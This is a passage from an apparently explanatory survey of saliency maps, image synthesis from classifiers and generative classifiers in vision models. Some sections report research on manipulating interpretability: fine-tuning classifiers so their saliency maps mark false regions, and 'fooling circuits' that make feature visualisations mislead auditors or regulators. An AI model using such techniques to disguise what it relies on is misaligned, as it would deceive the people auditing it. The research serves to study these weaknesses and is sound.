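An attack shows why robust training might favour this classifier. Suppose the signal is +1 and the attacker lowers all five numbers by 0.35. The plain sum becomes 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, so the answer flips. The conjectured classifier gives 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75, so the answer stays correct. Networks that the team trained against changes of 0.35 marked only the signal, as conjectured.

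A leaked gradient is still a correct derivative, because adding a signal at an empty place would change the sum. But it is not a record of what the network used on this image.

### Training a model to show a false map

A developer can also make a map misleading on purpose. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) fine-tuned trained ImageNet classifiers with an extra penalty on their saliency maps. One version of the penalty pushed the maps to mark the frame of every image, wherever the object was. Others moved the map away from its original centre or removed from it the pixels that had ranked highest. The table gives the range of accuracy across all the manipulations, and the share of 10,000 test images on which Grad-CAM marked the frame after the classifier was fine-tuned to produce that result.

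| Network | Original accuracy | After manipulation | Grad-CAM fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% | 81.8% |

The manipulation lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and it worked on a method that passes randomisation tests. Training a model to give false maps under one method sometimes made its maps false under others too. A ResNet-50 trained to give false LRP maps also gave false Grad-CAM maps on 42% of images, and false gradient maps, drawn at an inner layer, on 81%. Training a model to give false Grad-CAM maps usually affected the other methods less.

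The team also tried to swap the maps for two objects in one picture, so that the map for "African elephant" marked a fire engine. With LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of test images for VGG-19 but failed on DenseNet-121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the manipulation had changed what the networks used, in which case the new maps could be accurate. Using a DenseNet-121, they deleted pixels in order of importance. Deleting the pixels that the original map ranked highest hurt the manipulated network as much as it hurt the original network. Deleting those that the false map ranked highest did less harm than deleting random pixels.

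Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation. A robust ResNet-50 learned to mark the frame in its Grad-CAM maps while its accuracy on clean and attacked images stayed about the same. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and the network lost about ten points of top-five accuracy (the share of images whose right label is among its five best guesses) when it produced a convincing false map.

SmoothGrad did worse in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023), which used the same technique to make input gradients point to the top left corner of every image. The networks were as accurate as normally trained ones. On images of a digit among distracting patches, this training reduced the overlap between each map and the true digit (1 is a perfect match) from 0.117 to 0.002 for the plain gradient, from 0.295 to 0.040 for Grad-CAM and from 0.252 to 0.158 for SmoothGrad,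 although it targeted only the plain gradient.

The result for their own method, DiET, barely changed, from 0.461 to 0.454. DiET fine-tunes a copy of the model until erasing the unneeded pixels no longer alters the output, then marks the pixels that remain. Strictly, the map describes the copy, but the copies gave the same answer as the manipulated models on at least 97% of images.

The logit-shift argument showed that a model can have false logit gradients without losing any accuracy. These experiments show that a little fine-tuning is enough to produce them in practice.

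### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Most models are built by developers who don't mean to deceive, so a more common worry is that a model has picked up a spurious cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The cues were a hospital tag that appeared on the images of a single class, a striped pattern, and a slight blur of the background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images of other classes switched the model's answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

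They then scored each model's maps for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the plain gradient scored 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it. On dog photographs, it scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. So a person who saw the tag highlighted could not tell whether the model used it. When the cue was a blur, none of the methods reliably showed that the model depended on it.

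The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. The SmoothGrad median stayed at 3 when people were told about possible cues. The only group that rejected the model, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with examples.

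*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a score that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some types may detect unknown cues. Even so, a map can help human inspectors only if they recognise what it marks. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. They propose replacing inspection by eye with statistics over many maps.

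In a similar test, Bhalla and colleagues put a barely visible patch of noise on every healthy chest X-ray in a dataset. A model trained on the dataset relied entirely on the patch, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the patches to the pneumonia images. The saliency map's overlap with the patch was zero for Grad-CAM, 0.017 for the plain gradient and 0.045 for SmoothGrad. It was 0.528 for FullGrad, which also uses gradients from the network's inner layers, and 0.821 for DiET.

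### Informative and uninformative watermarks

In a well-known example, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that LRP maps of horse photographs marked a photographer's watermark, which was more common in pictures of horses than of cars. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the maps had marked the watermark because the model used it or because it stood out. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

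The first group of networks used the watermark, since their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label. But all five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups, including the networks trained on images without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter.

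When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, several methods gave the watermark less importance. One would expect this of methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value.

The result is strong evidence against assuming that such maps show what a model uses, but the team used only one standard network design, dropped the signs of the maps and did not test the plain gradient. Their first group of networks relied only partly on the watermark, so even a perfect method might have shown only a modest difference.

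Stronger reliance on a feature may be easier to see in saliency maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes horse and zebra classifiers trained with growing shares of watermarked images. It averages the importance of 12 named segments over many images. When a quarter of the images were watermarked, the watermark already ranked about second in importance, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. At the highest shares, it changed accuracy by 50 points.

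*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports similar results with a planted marker. On marked images, the strongest point of the map fell on the 5-by-5-pixel marker 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell in the corner where the marker would have been 56% and 92% of the time. Maps that mark this empty corner are correct, even though they look like malfunctions, because the model had learned to detect the marker there.

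### Faithful maps and human-looking maps

A map is *faithful* if it marks the pixels that affect the model's output. It can also resemble what people look at, which is a separate property. Suppose a classifier tells horses from cars, and a photograph shows a white horse in a dark field with a bright watermark in the corner. Let *h* and *w* be the average brightness of the horse's pixels and of the watermark's, from 0 to 1. The classifier outputs "horse" if this number is positive:

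$$m = 6w + h - 3$$

When both are 1, *m* is 4 and the answer is "horse". Blacking out the horse lowers *m* to 3, so the answer is still "horse", but blacking out the watermark lowers *m* to −2 and changes the answer to "car".

The gradient, summed over each region, is 6 for the watermark and 1 for the horse. A map that shows this is faithful, but it looks wrong because most of its weight is on the watermark in the corner. An edge detector would draw a neat outline of the horse, and a person could easily conclude from it that the model recognises horses, even though the model calls a horse without the watermark a car.

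Localisation scores, a common way to grade saliency maps, measure how much of a map falls on the labelled object. A map that outlines the object can score well even if the model relies on something else, so *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) separates localisation from faithfulness, which is whether a map marks what the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that real photographs have no well-defined correct map, because a model may use the background. It builds a test from geometric shapes on backgrounds that are equally common in every class, so that only the shape can determine the answer. In text too, methods that do well on faithfulness tests often miss the words that people mark as evidence, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

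Trust ratings come closer to measuring whether a map looks right to people than whether it marks what the model uses. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that 65 people rated maps as more sufficient and trustworthy when they came from adversarially trained networks with extra internal smoothing. The participants could judge whether a map looked like a good reason, but they could not see what the network had used. In a separate test, the smoothing did not reduce faithfulness. The paper also found that adversarial training alone concentrates maps on fewer pixels but can make them less stable, so that a map changes noticeably even though the output barely does.

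### What a robust model's map says about its concepts

Shah and colleagues' results give a good reason to prefer the gradients of robust networks when asking which pixels matter, but they don't show that the network will use the pixels a person would. The horse classifier is robust at the usual budget, because a change of 8/255 per pixel moves each average by at most 0.031. That lowers *m* from 4 by no more than 0.22, which leaves it well above zero. Adversarial training doesn't train a network to ignore a bright watermark, since an attacker with a small budget cannot remove it. A robust network could therefore rely on the watermark and have a clean saliency map that accurately shows this.

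Even when a saliency map marks the right features, it doesn't show how the model uses them, as Bhalla and colleagues note. For example, a network could separate the 0s and 1s in BlockMNIST by checking whether the middle of the digit is dark. Its gradient would fall inside the digit, as a person would expect, but the network would label a solid white disc "1".

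## What the ability to generate images shows

A saliency map can only mark parts of an existing photograph, but a search for an image that a model classifies as "dog" can turn noise into fur, legs and a muzzle. The generated image therefore seems to reveal more about the model's concepts. However, its structure can come from the model, from the starting image, or from rules that steer the search towards natural-looking results.

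### Drawing with a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from one ResNet-50, which they had adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 3. Their procedure is an ordinary attack towards a chosen class, with a large budget:

1. Shrink the training photographs of the class to 56 by 56 pixels, and measure their average and how their pixels vary together.
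2. Draw a random image with the same statistics and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels. This seed is a blur of typical colours.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen class, and move the image a distance of 1 in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the image is now more than 40 away from the seed, move it back to the nearest point within that distance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image has taken 60 steps.

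Kaur and colleagues used this limit. It allows visible but moderate changes to each pixel, so much of the broad colour layout probably comes from the seed. But the seed contains no eyes or fur, and no rule in the search favours natural images, so those details must come from the classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model because an ordinary classifier's gradients would add only meaningless changes.

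Two standard measures of picture quality gave conflicting results. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259, ahead of the 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. BigGAN did much better on FID, where lower scores are better, with 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the classifier used for the Inception Score may be more confident than it should be. This is a general problem with using one network to score pictures made from another.

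The robust ResNet-50 can generate convincing images of 1,000 kinds of object, but it classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. To generate a terrier, a model needs a gradient that leads towards terriers from a suitable starting point, but to recognise terriers it must label every one correctly, including those that look like other breeds.

The images that looked wrong were perhaps the most informative. The team used ℓ∞ adversarial training to train a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then tried to turn zebras into horses by following its gradient. The results were not plausible horses, and the classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. Robust training had not given this network the concept of a horse, because the background was enough to do the task. Images from an ℓ2-trained version looked much better.

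### Adding an image prior

An ordinary classifier can also yield recognisable pictures if the search favours natural-looking images. A constraint that favours such images regardless of the model is called an image prior. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used an image prior to generate pictures from seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They wrote the change to the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once. They also added noise and shifted the image by up to five pixels during the search.

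Adding a coarser layer strengthens broad changes relative to fine ones, as an example with a row of four pixels shows. Suppose the gradient is (1.1, −0.9, 1.1, −0.9), which combines a uniform brightening of 0.1 with stripes of strength 1. An ordinary step of size 1 adds this gradient to the image, so the stripes are ten times as strong as the brightening. If a second layer has a single large pixel covering all four, changing that pixel changes the whole row, so its gradient is the sum of the four, 0.4. One step on both layers then changes the row by (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5). The stripes still have strength 1, but the brightening has grown to 0.5.

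In a full-size image, the largest pixel covers 50,176 small ones, so the same arrangement would strengthen uniform changes by a factor of about 50,000. The layers in between strengthen patches and outlines by smaller amounts. The real method blends neighbouring pixels instead of copying them, but the effect is similar. The search can still use fine static, but broad shapes grow much faster.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the parts of this prior on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They searched for an image that matched a caption about the University of Cambridge. When they changed the pixels directly, the result looked like noise. Adding noise during the search revealed some structure, and adding shifts produced the shapes of buildings. The picture became fully recognisable only when the search used all the resolutions. CLIP and the caption stayed the same throughout, so the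 improvement came from the changes to the search.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed this into a general image generator that needs no training of its own. If *P*ᵣ is the layer with *r* by *r* pixels, the image is

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. CLIP turns the image and the caption into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings, and the search makes the two lists point in similar directions. Fort and Whitaker took 100 steps, averaging the gradients over three CLIP models and 32 noisy, shifted copies of the image, and obtained images of volcanoes, street scenes and national flags. They could also recover a photograph's main objects, colours and style from its embedding.

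The prior contains no information about volcanoes, so that content must have come from CLIP. To that extent, the pictures show that an ordinary model can contain a lot of information about how things look. But Fort and Whitaker stress that images that look like noise can match the same embedding almost perfectly. The prior determines which of the matching images the search finds, and a viewer can't tell from the picture that the others exist.

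They suggest that the ability to generate images might serve as a proxy for robustness. CLIP is evidence against this, since it produced their pictures, yet Fort's earlier work, which they cite, shows that small changes to the pixels easily fool it. They also describe adversarial examples as a symptom of searches that ignore the structure of natural images. That may be true, but an attacker can still use such a search.

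Some of the tidiness came from extra instructions. Fort and Whitaker gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight because CLIP otherwise tended to spell out the requested content in the picture. They also gave "multiple exposure" a negative weight to prevent several images from appearing on top of one another. These are sensible ways to get a better picture, but they can hide important facts about CLIP's concepts, such as whether a picture of the word "volcano" matches the caption as well as a picture of a volcano does.

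Feature visualisation uses similar searches to find out what a single unit inside a network responds to. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) develops "fooling circuits" that a model's maker could use to make the resulting pictures mislead an auditor or regulator. It also argues that explaining a network through these pictures is sometimes impossible. As with saliency maps, a convincing picture is weaker evidence when the model's maker wanted to produce one.

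### Training a classifier to model images

A more direct approach is to train the model on what images look like. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that any classifier's logits define a probability density over images and labels, which ordinary training leaves largely unconstrained. A joint energy-based model, or JEM, trains that density. If *f*ⱼ is the logit of class *j*, adding up the joint density over all the classes gives the density of images alone:

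$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

*E* is the energy, which is low for images the model treats as probable. Nobody can calculate the constant *Z*, since that would require a sum over every possible image, but it doesn't affect the gradient. The training objective has two parts:

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first part rewards correct labels, as in ordinary training. The second rewards a high density at real images. Training on the second part involves generating images from the model by repeatedly stepping towards lower energy and adding a little noise, then adjusting the weights to lower the energy of real photographs and raise the energy of the generated images. Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit would leave the first part unchanged, but it would change the energy by −*g*(*x*), which would usually change the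 second part. Training on both parts therefore removes much of the freedom that makes ordinary logit gradients unreliable.

Training a model this way might also make it robust, since most adversarial examples look nothing like probable images. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several such models with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under a PGD attack and how much the attack changed an image's energy on average.

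| Training | Average energy difference | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM, a later JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

The original JEM could generate images, but it was only slightly more robust than an ordinary classifier. Its training compares photographs with images generated from the model, never with attacked photographs. An attacker needs just one nearby image that the classifier mislabels. The attack works even if the model assigns that image a low probability, because the classifier still has to label it.

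EB-JDAT, Jiang and colleagues' own method, combines generative training with a form of adversarial training by searching for high-energy images near each photograph and training the network to lower their energy. They report 68.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than the 66.12% under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so this is odd unless the two figures come from different versions of the model. An adaptive attack would be a useful check.

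Jiang and colleagues also write that adversarially trained networks lack generative ability, which seems to conflict with the pictures Santurkar and colleagues made using such networks. The two groups judge generative ability differently. An adversarially trained network's gradients can turn a suitable seed into a convincing object, but the difference in energy between its generated images and real photographs is much larger than it is for a JEM.

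### How a diffusion model classifies

Text-to-image generators can also act as classifiers without any further training. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and Parti, which generates an image piece by piece. To classify a photograph with a diffusion model, they added noise to it and had the model remove the noise once for each possible class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The class whose reconstruction came closest to the original photograph was the answer:

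$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\|x-\tilde x(x_t, y, t)\|^2\Big]$$

Here *x*ₜ is the photograph with noise ε added at level *t*, *x̃* is the reconstruction and *w*ₜ is the weight for that noise level. The reconstruction error approximates how improbable the photograph is for a given class. If all classes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the most probable class is the one that makes the photograph most probable. Classifying this way is slow because the model has to reconstruct the photograph many times for every class.

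The tests came from an existing benchmark of 17 sets of distorted or altered images, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. One set contains pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of those that follow either the shape or the texture. *Error consistency* measures how much a model and a person agree in which images they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement expected by chance. For example, if each is right on 70% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 58%. With an error consistency of 0.31, they would agree on 71%.

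Imagen followed the shape 99% of the time, compared with 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its error consistency was 0.31, the highest of any model at that point. In a separate test of visual illusions, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and another generator, Muse, reconstructed ambiguous images in the ways people see them. For example, in the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, they placed each animal facing the right way.

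### Blur instead of generation

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training had taught the models to ignore fine texture. When they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on noisy images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 56% to 43% and its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Noise could therefore explain much of the shape bias but not the human-like errors.

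In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation. The version of Imagen in the earlier tests takes 64-by-64-pixel images, so the 224-by-224 benchmark images lost their fine detail before the model received them. The team shrank or blurred the same images before giving them to an open version of CLIP, which was not trained to generate images.

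| Model or group | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, full detail | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| CLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Blurred CLIP matched people on shape bias and made more human-like errors than Imagen. The people in the benchmark had seen each image for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is less sensitive to fine detail at such short exposures. Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength that worked best on the benchmark, which could have exaggerated the result. But a filter based on earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity did nearly as well, with an error consistency of 0.365.

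The experiment shows that blur is enough to produce Imagen's scores, though it doesn't prove that blur caused them in Imagen. Blur explains less about the other two generators. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti received 256 by 256, so resizing removed no detail, and both still had a shape bias above 90%. But their error consistency was lower than that of unblurred CLIP. Imagen, which received small images, was the only generator with unusually human-like errors.

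### Shortcuts

Generative classifiers have a clearer advantage when a dataset contains a misleading cue. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a separate generator for each of five datasets. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The hardest test images are the exceptions, such as a water bird in a forest. The table gives accuracy on the hardest group of images or on images from a new source, depending on the dataset. All the models started from random weights, and the researchers tuned them without using the exceptions.

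| Dataset | Task | Ordinary classifier | Best method designed to resist shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Tissue from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

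The gains range from very large to almost nothing. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was also much less accurate on ordinary test data (79.8% against 90.6%).

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to a difference in training. An ordinary classifier can label most water birds correctly from the water alone. Its loss on those images then falls close to zero, so further training on them teaches it little about the bird. A generator has to model every part of the image, including the bird, even if it already models the water well. Measurements during training on CivilComments fit this explanation. The ordinary classifier's gradient with respect to its weights soon vanished on comments where the shortcut worked, while the generator's did not.

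Learning to generate was not enough by itself. In one experiment, the team trained a language model both to predict the text of a comment and to output a label at the end. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when they trained it only to label. The same kind of network reached 61.4% when its generative predictions determined the label: it predicted the text separately for each label, and the label that made the text most probable was chosen. So a model can learn to generate its inputs and still rely on a shortcut when it classifies them.

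Li and colleagues used a simple simulation to test which features generative classifiers rely on. Each input had one number that reliably determined the label, one that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand that were noise. A simple generative method put almost no weight on the unreliable number after training on 16 examples, while logistic regression, an ordinary classifier, relied on it until it had been trained on thousands. But when the reliable number was made four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and exceptional cases.

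They conclude that generative classifiers favour features that predict the label consistently. In Waterbirds, that feature is the bird, which is also what people use. If every wolf in a dataset stood in snow and every dog on grass, the background would be at least as consistent as the animal, and favouring consistent features would not stop a generative classifier from using it.

### Varying the generative share

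All these comparisons involve models that differ in several ways at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held the design and data fixed and varied only the balance between the two parts of the JEM objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,c\,\mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

The generative part, ℒ*G*, rewards the model for assigning high density to real images, and ℒ*D* rewards it for predicting the correct labels. The factor *c* keeps the gradients of the two parts at a similar size. Setting α to 0 gives an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 1 gives a purely generative model. The team trained models at 11 values of α and compared them with people in six ways.

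The best balance depended on the comparison. Agreement with people about which parts of an image identify an object was highest at α = 0.3. Judgements of how glossy a surface looks were most human-like at 0.5, and judgements of which two image patches are more similar at 0.6. Models with α = 0.8 best matched the spread of labels that people give to the same CIFAR-10 image. The team reports that intermediate values were also best for recognising distorted images and for conflicts between shape and texture.

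Neither end of the scale gave the best result in any of the six comparisons. At the generative end, this is partly due to the design, because a model trained without labels can hardly be expected to name objects, which is why the team left α = 1 out of one of its shape-bias comparisons. Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share, up to about 0.7, so the claim that a middle value is best depends partly on including accuracy. Some generative training improved on the ordinary classifier in every comparison, which is the more informative result.

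The controlled comparison also changed an earlier conclusion. A 2021 study had found that a generative model predicted human judgements of gloss better than an ordinary classifier, but the two models had different designs. With the model design held fixed, the purely discriminative JEM did better than the purely generative one, and a mixture of the two did best. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that human alignment does not guarantee robustness or safety, and the JEM that Jiang and colleagues attacked supports this warning.

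### Typical samples and extreme ones

Some people also cite the quality of generated images as a reason for optimism about AI alignment. Early writers on the subject worried that someone might specify human values almost completely but leave out one thing. For example, a powerful system that valued experience but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with copies of a single experience. The researcher Katja Grace points out that image generators have no such trouble with faces. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts it, a programmer who wrote rules for drawing a face might forget the nostrils, but a diffusion model doesn't. If a system can learn something as intricate as a face from examples, perhaps it can learn human values too.

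This is a reasonable answer to the fear of leaving something out, since learning from examples does capture many details that nobody thought to list. But according to the essay, a different failure remains. Generated faces are typical samples, so they are weak evidence of how a model responds to inputs selected by a powerful search. Suppose a model that scores faces gives a very high score to one meaningless image in every billion. Someone who checks a million random images has only a 0.1% chance of finding one, but a search for the highest score could find one directly.

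Experiments with image models support the reply. The same CLIP models produce a recognisable picture of Cambridge with one search and static with another. The JEM learned a density good enough to generate images, but a small attack still changed most of its answers. In both cases, the good pictures came from a part of the space of images where the model works well.

Whether better training could remove the failures is a separate question. In a 2018 exchange quoted in the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay leans towards Christiano's view. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may change and a correct label for each attacked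 input, and that nobody knows how to provide either for human values.

### The same picture from different networks

Even a perfect picture doesn't show how a network produces it. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared small networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so one can also display what each internal unit contributes as a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people had repeatedly chosen images they liked and bred new ones from them. The team trained other networks to draw the same images using ordinary gradient descent.

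The Picbreeder networks and the trained networks produced nearly identical images but represented them very differently. In the Picbreeder networks, units tended to correspond to meaningful parts of the image, and changing a single weight could open and close the mouth of a skull. In the trained networks, the same information was spread across many units, and changing a weight usually distorted the image in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation" and suggest that large models may have it too. That remains a hypothesis, because a network that draws one skull is very different from one trained on millions of photographs, and training on so many images may favor reusing the same parts more.

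## What people see in images made from a model

Researchers who make images from a model usually judge for themselves whether the results look right. Some have instead shown the images to people who knew nothing about the models and recorded what those people saw. Robust networks do very well in some of these experiments and badly in others, mainly because the researchers made the images in different ways.

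### Small changes that alter what people see

The best evidence of shared perception starts from an awkward implication. Adversarial training protects a network only against changes within its budget, so a larger change still alters the network's answer if someone aims it well. If robust networks respond to images much as people do, the same changes should alter people's answers too, although researchers had generally assumed that people were immune to them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 119 people. (An ANN is an artificial neural network.)

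They measured each change by its ℓ2 norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They focused on changes of up to 30, because random noise of that size did not affect how people categorised a photograph. A change of 30 still shifts a typical colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, so people can see it. It is also ten times the ℓ2 limit of 3 that researchers commonly use for adversarial training on ImageNet.

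The team made the images with four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They altered each photograph by running projected gradient descent on one of these networks, either to move the network away from the correct category or to make it choose a particular wrong one. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The team also mixed in blue circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for this.

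Changes of size 30 made using the network trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. When the team aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks of the same size on the ordinary network had little effect on people, although they fool that network easily. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, didn't move people towards that category either. Neither the size of the change nor the presence of some pixels from the target category can explain the result, so the robust network's gradients evidently lead to features that people use.

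The effect did not depend much on the starting photograph. People chose the target 55% of the time when the team started from pictures collected from the internet and social media. They chose it 70% of the time when the team started from pure noise, which contains no other object to compete with the target, though many of these pictures were still unconvincing. The team could also target new animal categories, with somewhat less success, by changing an image so that the network's internal response moved closer to its average response to 60 photographs of the animal.

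The result changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on an extremely brief glimpse. But even 800 milliseconds is short, and people had to choose one of nine labels. With more time and their own words, they might have described some of the images as dogs with strange markings.

This is much stronger evidence than Fort's lecture demonstration with two images, but the match between people and networks was incomplete. An attack works best on the network it was built from, and nobody can compute gradients through a person, so Gaziv and colleagues made the comparison fairer by testing the altered images on a second, separately trained robust network. The changes had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as much as the second network's. Between those two sizes, the network had often changed its answer while people had not. So even here,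 people and models don't share sensitivity in the strict sense, which would require people's judgement to change whenever the model's label does.

More robust training did not always bring a closer match to human perception. The network trained at a budget of 10 needed larger image changes than the one trained at 3 to have the same effect on people, and the one trained at 1 did worse than both. Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that robust networks find every small change that would alter human perception, or that every change they find would alter it. A follow-up, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), extended the approach from people's answers to neural activity in other primates.

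### Images that a network treats as identical

An attack is a search for a small change to an image that greatly changes the network's response. One can instead search for a completely different image that produces the same response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, called such images model metamers, after the word for colours that differ physically but look the same to people.

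The four-pixel classifier with logits 4*a* + 2*b* and 4*c* + 2*d* has many metamers, which are different images that produce the same logits. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.75, 0, 0.6, 0) have different patterns of light and dark, but both give logits of 3.0 and 2.4. If a person would put these two images in different categories, the logits do not capture a difference that matters to people.

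To make a metamer of a photograph, the team recorded the network's activations at one layer, *A*. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 gradient steps to reduce

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where *A*′ stands for the activations that the new image produces. Later layers receive only what this layer passes on, so if the activations match here, they also match in every later layer, and the network gives the same label. The team discarded any metamer whose activations did not match far better than those of randomly paired images, or whose label differed from the photograph's.

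About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. People categorized about 89% of natural photographs correctly in an earlier laboratory version of the task, and did at least as well online.

The team tested ten networks with ordinary training. For most of these networks, people could recognise metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the original photograph. Recognition fell in later layers, and was close to the 6% expected from guessing in the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, although the network labelled them just as it labelled the photographs. Late metamers from speech recognition networks also sounded like noise to people.

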